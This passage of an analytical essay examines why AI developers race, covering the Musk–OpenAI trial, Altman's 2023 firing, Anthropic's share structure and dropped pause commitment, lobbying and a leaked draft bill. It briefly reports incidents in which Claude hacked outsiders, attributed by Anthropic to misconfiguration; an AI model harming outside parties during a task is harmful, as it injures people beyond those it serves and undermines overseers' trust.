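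In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a plan that called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He also gave a reason for the safety work unrelated to reputation, writing that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. The plan can still be read cynically, because it calls morality a tool and because Brockman had privately preferred a for-profit less than three months earlier. OpenAI says it had decided in the meantime to see how much money it could raise as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit arm in March 2019.

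### What the trial decided

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that each side accused the other of self-interest. Musk told the court that Altman "stole a charity" by creating a for-profit that became the main part of OpenAI. One of his lawyers said that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI abandoned safety and enriched insiders. Altman and Brockman denied in court that they had dropped the founding mission and profited from doing so. Their lawyers argued that Musk had supported a for-profit himself, resented its success without him, and was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, which he had launched a year and a half before he sued.

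On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The law gave Musk three years to sue. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jury found that he already knew of the restructuring plans in 2021. His lawyer promised an appeal.

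The verdict did not settle why OpenAI's leaders acted as they did. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) points out that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. Even a ruling on the merits would have left the question of motive open, because the legal issue was whether OpenAI had broken an obligation to use charitable gifts for their stated purpose. A founder might break such an obligation to raise the money to beat a careless rival, or honor it for the sake of prestige.

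The jury's finding about dates is slightly more informative about Musk. If he knew of the plans in 2021, he waited until he owned a competitor before going to court. This fits OpenAI's accusation, although the 2023 Microsoft deal came in between and could have changed his mind. The damages of up to $150 billion would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, so he was not suing to enrich himself directly. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and break up the for-profit, which would have crippled xAI's strongest rival.

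### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI adopted a check of the kind that Brockman and Sutskever had wanted in 2017. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit company, and investors had no vote. Altman cited this in June 2023 as a reason not to worry about his power, telling an interviewer that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. The board fired him on November 17 of that year, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted to remove him.

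Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employee who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, also signed. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because the company was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out when the staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which already supplied the company's computers.

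Two of the four directors who removed Altman have since explained why. Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, testified for the Musk case in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever conceded that much of it came secondhand from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Helen Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

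A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman was removed because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required his removal. Neither the firm nor Sutskever was neutral, since the firm was reporting to a board that had taken over when Altman returned, and Sutskever had founded a competing company by the time he testified. But both accounts agree that the dispute was about whether the directors could trust Altman, which matters for control of the company whether or not he was moving too fast.

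Sutskever also testified that over the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed merging with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run both companies. He said he was very unhappy with the idea, and that it failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. If he remembers correctly, Anthropic's leaders considered taking charge of their largest competitor. They could have had good safety reasons, since the 2013 race model supports mergers as a way to reduce the number of competing teams, but a company that simply wanted to dominate the field would have considered it too.

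### OpenAI's restructuring

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it capped investors' returns. In March 2018 Altman was considering a cap of 50 times their investment, according to a message from Zilis in *OpenAI Email Archives*. The first investors eventually got a cap of 100 times. Returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit, and these could be very large if AGI produced unprecedented wealth.

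In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. Competition for money explains much of the proposal. The Japanese investor SoftBank agreed in early 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

Twelve former OpenAI employees, who had worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024, objected in a brief filed in Musk's case. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had told staff that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and had cited it when recruiting. One of them, Todor Markov, had come to believe that the company's charter was a smokescreen for attracting idealistic employees. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he and the others knew firsthand what managers had promised them, and the founders'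 emails about recruitment support their account.

OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Under the final structure, from October 2025, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion in January 2026, and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns and gave Altman no shares.

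OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and kept it only after officials intervened, so it did not willingly accept an outside check, as the power explanation predicts. But OpenAI's leaders had watched the earlier board almost destroy the company in a weekend, so they could sincerely have thought that this check was a bad one. It is unclear how much the nonprofit now constrains the company, because the two boards started out with almost the same members, who are unlikely to overrule on one board what they approved on the other.

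### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic designed its own check before the OpenAI crisis. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with the power to elect directors, and Anthropic created it so that people without a financial interest in the company could hold it to its mission. On October 26, 2026, the company filed to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the arrangement, which has five classes of stock. Four of them determine most of who owns and controls the company:

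| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | At most 49.9% of the vote on most matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

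Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts another block of 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. Each could give away up to 98% and still have a say in how the founders cast that 50.1%.

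The favorable interpretation is that the founders' voting power would protect decisions made for safety. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that it is meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model because it was dangerous, shareholders might try to elect new directors or sell the company to someone less cautious, and the founders could stop them. The giving pledge somewhat supports this interpretation, because if the founders keep it, they will give up most of an enormous fortune, which is hard to explain by greed.

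But the pledge costs the founders money without reducing their control, so it is poor evidence against a desire for power. Critics can also ask why the founders had to hold the 50.1%, since giving it to the trust would have prevented investors from taking control just as well. The trust already elects most of the board, so investors could not have taken over the board even without the founders' share. The share gives the founders, who previously had no extra votes, control over the remaining directors and most other questions that go to shareholders.

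The founders could answer that OpenAI's experience shows the danger of leaving control to a few outsiders who may misjudge a crisis. Because power is split between two bodies, neither the trustees nor the founders control everything. The arrangement also avoids the danger that Brockman and Sutskever described to Musk, because no single person controls the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, it follows the split among the Class A votes. The share keeps its power until the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three were left, any two of them could apparently direct just over half of Anthropic's votes. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are two of the seven founders.

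The trust, whose trustees include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the more important limit on Amodei because it elects most of the board, which could dismiss him. But OpenAI's board had the same legal power in 2023, and if Anthropic's trustees ever had Amodei removed, employees with valuable shares might also threaten to follow him elsewhere. The trust's power does not expire, but the company can amend it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies, the founders have enough votes to stop investors from weakening the trust, and over half the votes they would need to weaken it themselves.

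Founder control is common among technology companies, which makes it weaker evidence for either interpretation. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta, and he doesn't claim to need them to protect humanity from AI. Companies with more than one class of stock have tended to outperform comparable stocks in their first three years, so Anthropic's investors may not be giving up much by accepting the arrangement.

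A company can be protected from its investors without being answerable to anyone else. The public has no say in choosing Anthropic's trustees or founders, although the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) raises a similar financial problem, since people who own no AI stocks would still suffer in an AI downturn.

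### When control is compatible with safety

Founders motivated by safety would want control too, so it is more useful to ask who could stop a company's leaders if they turned out to be wrong about themselves. Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 letter to Musk suggests this question. They objected that the structure would let him become a dictator if he changed his mind, though they did not claim that he intended to become one. Musk's proposal was weak by this standard because his own appointees could have preserved his control. OpenAI's original board had the formal power to stop the company's leaders, but failed when it acted. Anthropic's trust looks stronger than Musk's proposal, but it will not be properly tested until the trustees and the founders seriously disagree.

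The founders' emails are also much better evidence about OpenAI than about its rivals. Musk's lawsuit exposed the arguments of four people at a small laboratory in 2017, but no similar documents show how Anthropic's founders discussed control when they left OpenAI, or what Zuckerberg and Hassabis write to their colleagues about AGI. OpenAI's leaders may look more ambitious than the others partly because litigation made their private emails public.

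## Safety commitments, their costs, and lobbying

When OpenAI's founders argued about control in 2017, they had no product to sell, so they had little to lose by being cautious. By 2026, a leading developer could lose customers, revenue or its place in the race by adopting a safety measure. OpenAI and Anthropic had each made a promise about what they would do in that situation.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

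In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

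This promise could help distinguish between the explanations for racing. The good-actor argument requires only that some careful developer build AGI first, so a company that accepted the argument could step aside for another careful company. A company that wanted power would lose it by stepping aside. A company under competitive pressure would struggle to keep the promise, because few investors want to fund work that might go to a rival. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the promise, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap.

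The charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. The clause also applied only to a project that was ahead of OpenAI, so two companies that each believed they were slightly ahead could both keep such a promise and never stop racing.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of OpenAI's principles, leaves out the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a prediction, not a commitment, and it doesn't require OpenAI to give up its own project. But it suits a close race better than the old promise did, because several companies at about the same level could pause together.

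Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be an overstatement, since the charter was still on the company's website in June and the new principles don't cancel it. But Altman promised in those principles to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he didn't explain the status of the commitment to step aside.

In April 2026, the month he published the principles, he also wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. This kind of sharing lets people use AI, but OpenAI still decides how to build it and on what terms to offer it. OpenAI also makes money from this sharing, so it is a much weaker signal than stepping aside would be.

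The closest OpenAI has come to stepping aside was probably the merger with Anthropic that, by Sutskever's account, its board discussed in November 2023.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each a package of safeguards required once a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these safeguards were supposed to keep the risk acceptable, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it fell short. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures can't keep up.

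The policy changed what companies did. To meet the policy's third level, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version, which is some of the best evidence that Amodei's race to the top can work.

But Anthropic also loosened some commitments as it came closer to having to meet them. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the same month it put the third level into effect, it stopped requiring that level to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from the few employees who could steal a model. That argument is plausible, but a company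 that writes, interprets and revises its own standard can usually find a good case for relaxing it.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without the pause commitment. It separates the company's own plans, which hold regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own. The policy attributes this to a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

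Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons in its announcement:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But laboratory trials didn't clearly show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not going to require the same safeguards of everyone.
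- One company couldn't provide some of the safeguards by itself. A report by RAND judged that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was a reason, according to Firstpost.

The safety and incentive explanations both fit this reasoning. A developer that fears careless rivals wouldn't want to hand them the lead, and one under commercial pressure wouldn't want to accept a restriction that its rivals avoid. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and it admitted in 2026 that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before it had ever had to stop, in the same month it first had its powerful Mythos models. Withdrawing a promise early is more honest than breaking it at the crucial moment. Still, a promise to pause can influence rivals before anyone has to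 pause. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly.

Version 3.0 replaced the old commitment with promises that depend on competitors. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
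| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A player in a stag hunt would make promises like these, to stop if the others do. A company that only wanted to win would not offer to use its lead for safety. But Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it carries on when in doubt. Groves applied a similar rule to the German bomb, which kept him racing long after the evidence suggested there wasn't one. Because several developers are close together, Anthropic will rarely be sure that nobody is about to catch up. Anthropic (2026) lists four more revisions of the policy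 by July 2026, so even these terms may not last.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it couldn't later change course. One commenter replies that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He says that when he asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they denied that there had been a clear promise and told him to hold the company to the scaling policy instead. This is one critic's memory of private conversations, but if it is accurate, employees pointed him to a commitment that the company later dropped.

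Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The race to the top makes this worse, because rivals that copied Anthropic's policy in 2023 can also copy its retreat.

### Calvin's nine criticisms

In October 2026, after a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked what kind of company Anthropic was. He listed nine things Anthropic had done over the previous year, and Amodei answered on October 21 in a long public post. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes both sides.

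| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips and has made deals for $500 billion of computing power. Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks, and the company spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research. | This is ordinary business, and it began before he called for a slower pace. |
| Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It also wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models it uses only internally. | The company needed the flexibility. |
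| Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration, not by misaligned goals. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It gave Congress a draft bill that would override state laws and make dangerous models hard to block. | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility. |

Calvin also argued, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have condemned them as proof that OpenAI put profit above human survival. His test is a good way to look for self-serving beliefs because it changes the company but keeps the conduct the same. Critics could also use it by asking whether they would praise OpenAI for the sacrifices that Anthropic makes.

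Amodei agreed that some of the examples were mistakes, and wrote that companies of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism almost every day. Calvin, in his list as Mowshowitz gives it, conceded that the draft bill had good provisions and that Anthropic had backed away from its letter to Congress.

They still disagreed about the first two rows of the table. Amodei defended much of this conduct as a consequence of the race to the top, which he said is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. By that reasoning, a bigger computing deal contributes to safety. But the same reasoning could excuse almost anything that keeps Anthropic in front, unless the company can say how much acceleration would be too much.

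### What Amodei's examples cost

Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly decisions for safety over the same year far outweighed Calvin's list, and he gave nine examples. The examples vary widely in how strongly they support his claim.

He put particular weight on the delayed release of Mythos. Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a long time in this industry, and by October Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

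The delay cost Anthropic sales, and a company interested only in revenue would probably have released the models sooner. It also helped the business somewhat, since a wave of cyberattacks traced to Mythos could have led to lawsuits and new laws. More importantly for the race, a company that delays a release can still use the model in its own research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress can undermine a joint slowdown.

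The biological safeguards are a steadier cost. Amodei says they are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals mention them when competing for customers. The filters are also expensive to run. Anthropic has some selfish reason to pay for them, because an attack planned with Claude could ruin the company, but its rivals face the same danger and apparently accept looser filters. Amodei also says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Of the nine items, the safeguards are probably the best evidence that Anthropic pays for safety when its competitors don't.

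Anthropic's clash with the US defense department did it the most political damage. In February 2026 the department pressed Anthropic to lift restrictions on the military's use of its models, in a dispute over weapons and surveillance. Hours before the deadline, the company refused what the department called its "best and final" offer, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026). President Trump then barred the federal government from using Anthropic's products, with six months to wind down, as *AI 158 The Department of War* recounts. The department also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026) describes this as a "heavy blow" to the business. Amodei apologized for how he had handled the crisis but planned to challenge the label in court.

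A company that cared only about money or good relations with the government would probably have accepted the offer. But the dispute was about how the military uses AI, not how fast Anthropic builds it. During the dispute, Amodei pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

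Two days before that statement, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. In the same week, it defended one limit at great cost and gave up another that had not yet required it to pause. This may be because Anthropic could refuse some military uses and keep developing better models, but it couldn't pause alone and stay in front. The company seems willing to lose a lot of business for its principles as long as it remains at the frontier.

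Other items served the business more directly:

- Amodei says Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when doing so was politically dangerous, and argued for a stronger version. The law requires leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had published such a plan since 2023, so the law asked it for little that it wasn't already doing.
- Export controls on chips hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Its support for them is still of some interest, because Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting them.
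- Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control gives up revenue, but it also makes it harder for competitors to train their models on Claude's answers.
- Anthropic gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That is a large gift, and evidence against greed, but it doesn't slow development or reduce anyone's control of the company.
- Detailed safety reports, and an essay on AI policy, cost much less. They also help the company's reputation for care.

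Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons.

Many of Calvin's items concern how fast Anthropic is moving, while most of Amodei's concern how carefully it handles what it has already built. None of Amodei's nine examples required Anthropic to slow its own research toward more powerful models. They are good evidence against the view that its talk of safety is only a cover for profit, but much weaker evidence that it would give up its position in the race.

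Anthropic also attracts this kind of criticism because it published specific promises. A company that never promised to pause can't break that promise, so counting broken commitments would make the least committed developers look best.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said its investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

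Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged its staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

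Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. Without seeing the messages and the rules, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious leak or used its rules against awkward employees. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence of why OpenAI races. They matter more for judging whether a developer is careful, because outsiders can check that only if staff are free to give evaluators accurate information.

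Anthropic promises in its scaling policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. The same promise from OpenAI wouldn't have settled this case, though the company's critics might want one, because the case concerned confidential information rather than criticism.

### China as an argument against regulation

Companies show some of their priorities when they lobby governments about rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) studies what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the common argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He quotes what OpenAI and Google told the US government in March 2025 as it prepared its AI plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome.

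That spring, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation used the same argument. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group, who called the ban "important in the race against China". A lobbyist argued that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The ban did not become law.

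The lobbyist had a reasonable point about inconsistent rules. Following many different state laws can be expensive, especially for small companies. The point is valid even though AI companies profit from it, just as British gunmakers in 1909 could be right about German shipyards while hoping for orders. But it supports a single national standard, and the moratorium would have stopped the states without creating one. China adds little to the case, since the expense would exist even if China had no AI industry, and a state law on AI products applies to Chinese companies selling there as well as to American ones.

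Abiri argues that the case for sacrificing regulation depends on three assumptions. Extra speed must produce a lasting lead, rules must slow companies down a lot, and moving faster without rules must make the country safer. He disputes each of them:

- On the lasting lead, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- On the cost of rules, he argues that clear ones can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is reassuring about rules on testing and disclosure, but less so about a rule that made a company hold back its best model for months.
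- On security, he argues that deregulation would leave cyberattacks and disinformation unchecked in the near term, put biological weapons within reach of more people in the medium term, and in the long term lead countries to deploy AGI that they can't control.

The shrinking gap supports both sides of the argument. If leads disappear within months, a country gains little by sacrificing safety to get one. But a country that slowed down alone might also fall behind within months, as the lobbyists fear.

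Arbel and Tokson partly answer this fear by arguing that the leader's progress helps its followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If followers depend this much on the leader, they would slow down somewhat if it did. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies spread slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted decades because they depend on factories and practical skill.

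They also warn that talk of a race can give laboratories "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. But senators from both parties, who don't own AI companies, have used the same language about China, and some of them presumably fear a Chinese lead and aren't looking for an excuse.

Companies also use competition with China to support different policies. OpenAI and Google cited it when arguing about American rules, while Anthropic mainly cites it to support limits on chip exports. Each company's position suits its own interests. Export controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips. But the two policies would have very different effects on safety, and legislators have to judge them on those effects.

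The AI industry has also funded opposing sides in political campaigns. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These sums show that the donors care about the rules, but not whether they care about safety or about which companies the rules would favor.

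### Anthropic's draft bill

Given that donation, the bill that leaked in October 2026 surprised many of Anthropic's allies. The company had shared it privately with a few congressional offices. It would have replaced parts of state law with federal rules. The government would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model.

Safety advocates said they were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked AI bill because it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long known for promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

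Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints and criticizes. They disagreed about several provisions:

| Provision | Cimino's defense | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding state laws | Congress should do this only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. States would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. | The national standard in the draft was not strong enough to justify the trade. |
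| Blocking a model | The power is substantial, so courts should guard against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. | Mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later. |
| The level of risk that triggers the rules | The draft copied California's threshold, and it is probably time to reconsider it. | The threshold was a compromise from a time when AI looked less dangerous. |

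Mowshowitz also objected that the developer would choose its own evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He agreed that officials could abuse a power to block models, but thought Anthropic had chosen to protect its business. He judged the bill as a whole to be stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no bill.

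Cimino's best argument was that some members of Congress would reject any AI law that didn't also restrain regulation, and that a weaker law might be better than none. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a Democrat and a Republican in the House had already proposed overriding state laws for three years in June 2026. A safety group had complained that their draft did too little about advanced AI. But a company that begins with a compromise leaves its allies less room to negotiate. Anthropic was also still circulating the text in September, the month Amodei called for a slower pace. Cimino said the ideas on pacing were too new to include.

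The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. A company that wanted no regulation would not have proposed outside evaluators or any power to block models. Yet Anthropic was most cautious about orders to stop, the power that could harm it most. The power explanation predicts that a company will accept tolerable rules and resist those that threaten its position, and the draft fits that pattern. But Anthropic may also have sincerely feared that a government would misuse such an order, and it had reason to after its clash with the defense department.

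Anthropic promised to revise the language on state laws, and in October Amodei said the bill was one of the things the company should have handled better. He published his own principles for AI legislation in November. On December 7 he said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

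If so, the bill is weak evidence about Amodei's own motives. It is better evidence about the company, because his staff produced terms that suited Anthropic without his asking. A careful founder may not be enough to keep a company careful once it has thousands of decisions to make and a business to protect.

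## Whether developers slow down when rivals agree to

Developers often say they can't slow down because their rivals wouldn't. That became harder to claim on September 12, 2026, when the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. The months from July to December provide a rough natural experiment on why developers race. If competition alone drives them, they should welcome a joint slowdown but do little on their own. If they race for safety, they should also accept some disadvantage before their rivals do. If they want power, they should favor rules that protect their lead.

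### The employees' statement

In June Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. But Anthropic didn't offer to stop, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, so several well-resourced laboratories would have to pause together. OpenAI published a report the same week, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes its view that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

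Each position gave the company holding it a reason to wait for someone else. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't believe Anthropic's position. He said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead."

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. These tools would make it possible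 to slow down later, but the letter did not ask any company to slow down now, and it did not commit its signers to anything.

In the letter, people who know the competitive pressure firsthand give the incentive explanation. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. This is good evidence of what the signers believed, but that belief is also comfortable for someone who wants to keep working at an AI company.

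The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, each side will stop if it expects the others to, so people who prefer a joint stop may keep racing only because they don't know their rivals prefer it too. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

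### Amodei's plan and its limit

Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis at 7 p.m. called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Altman also told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slower development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

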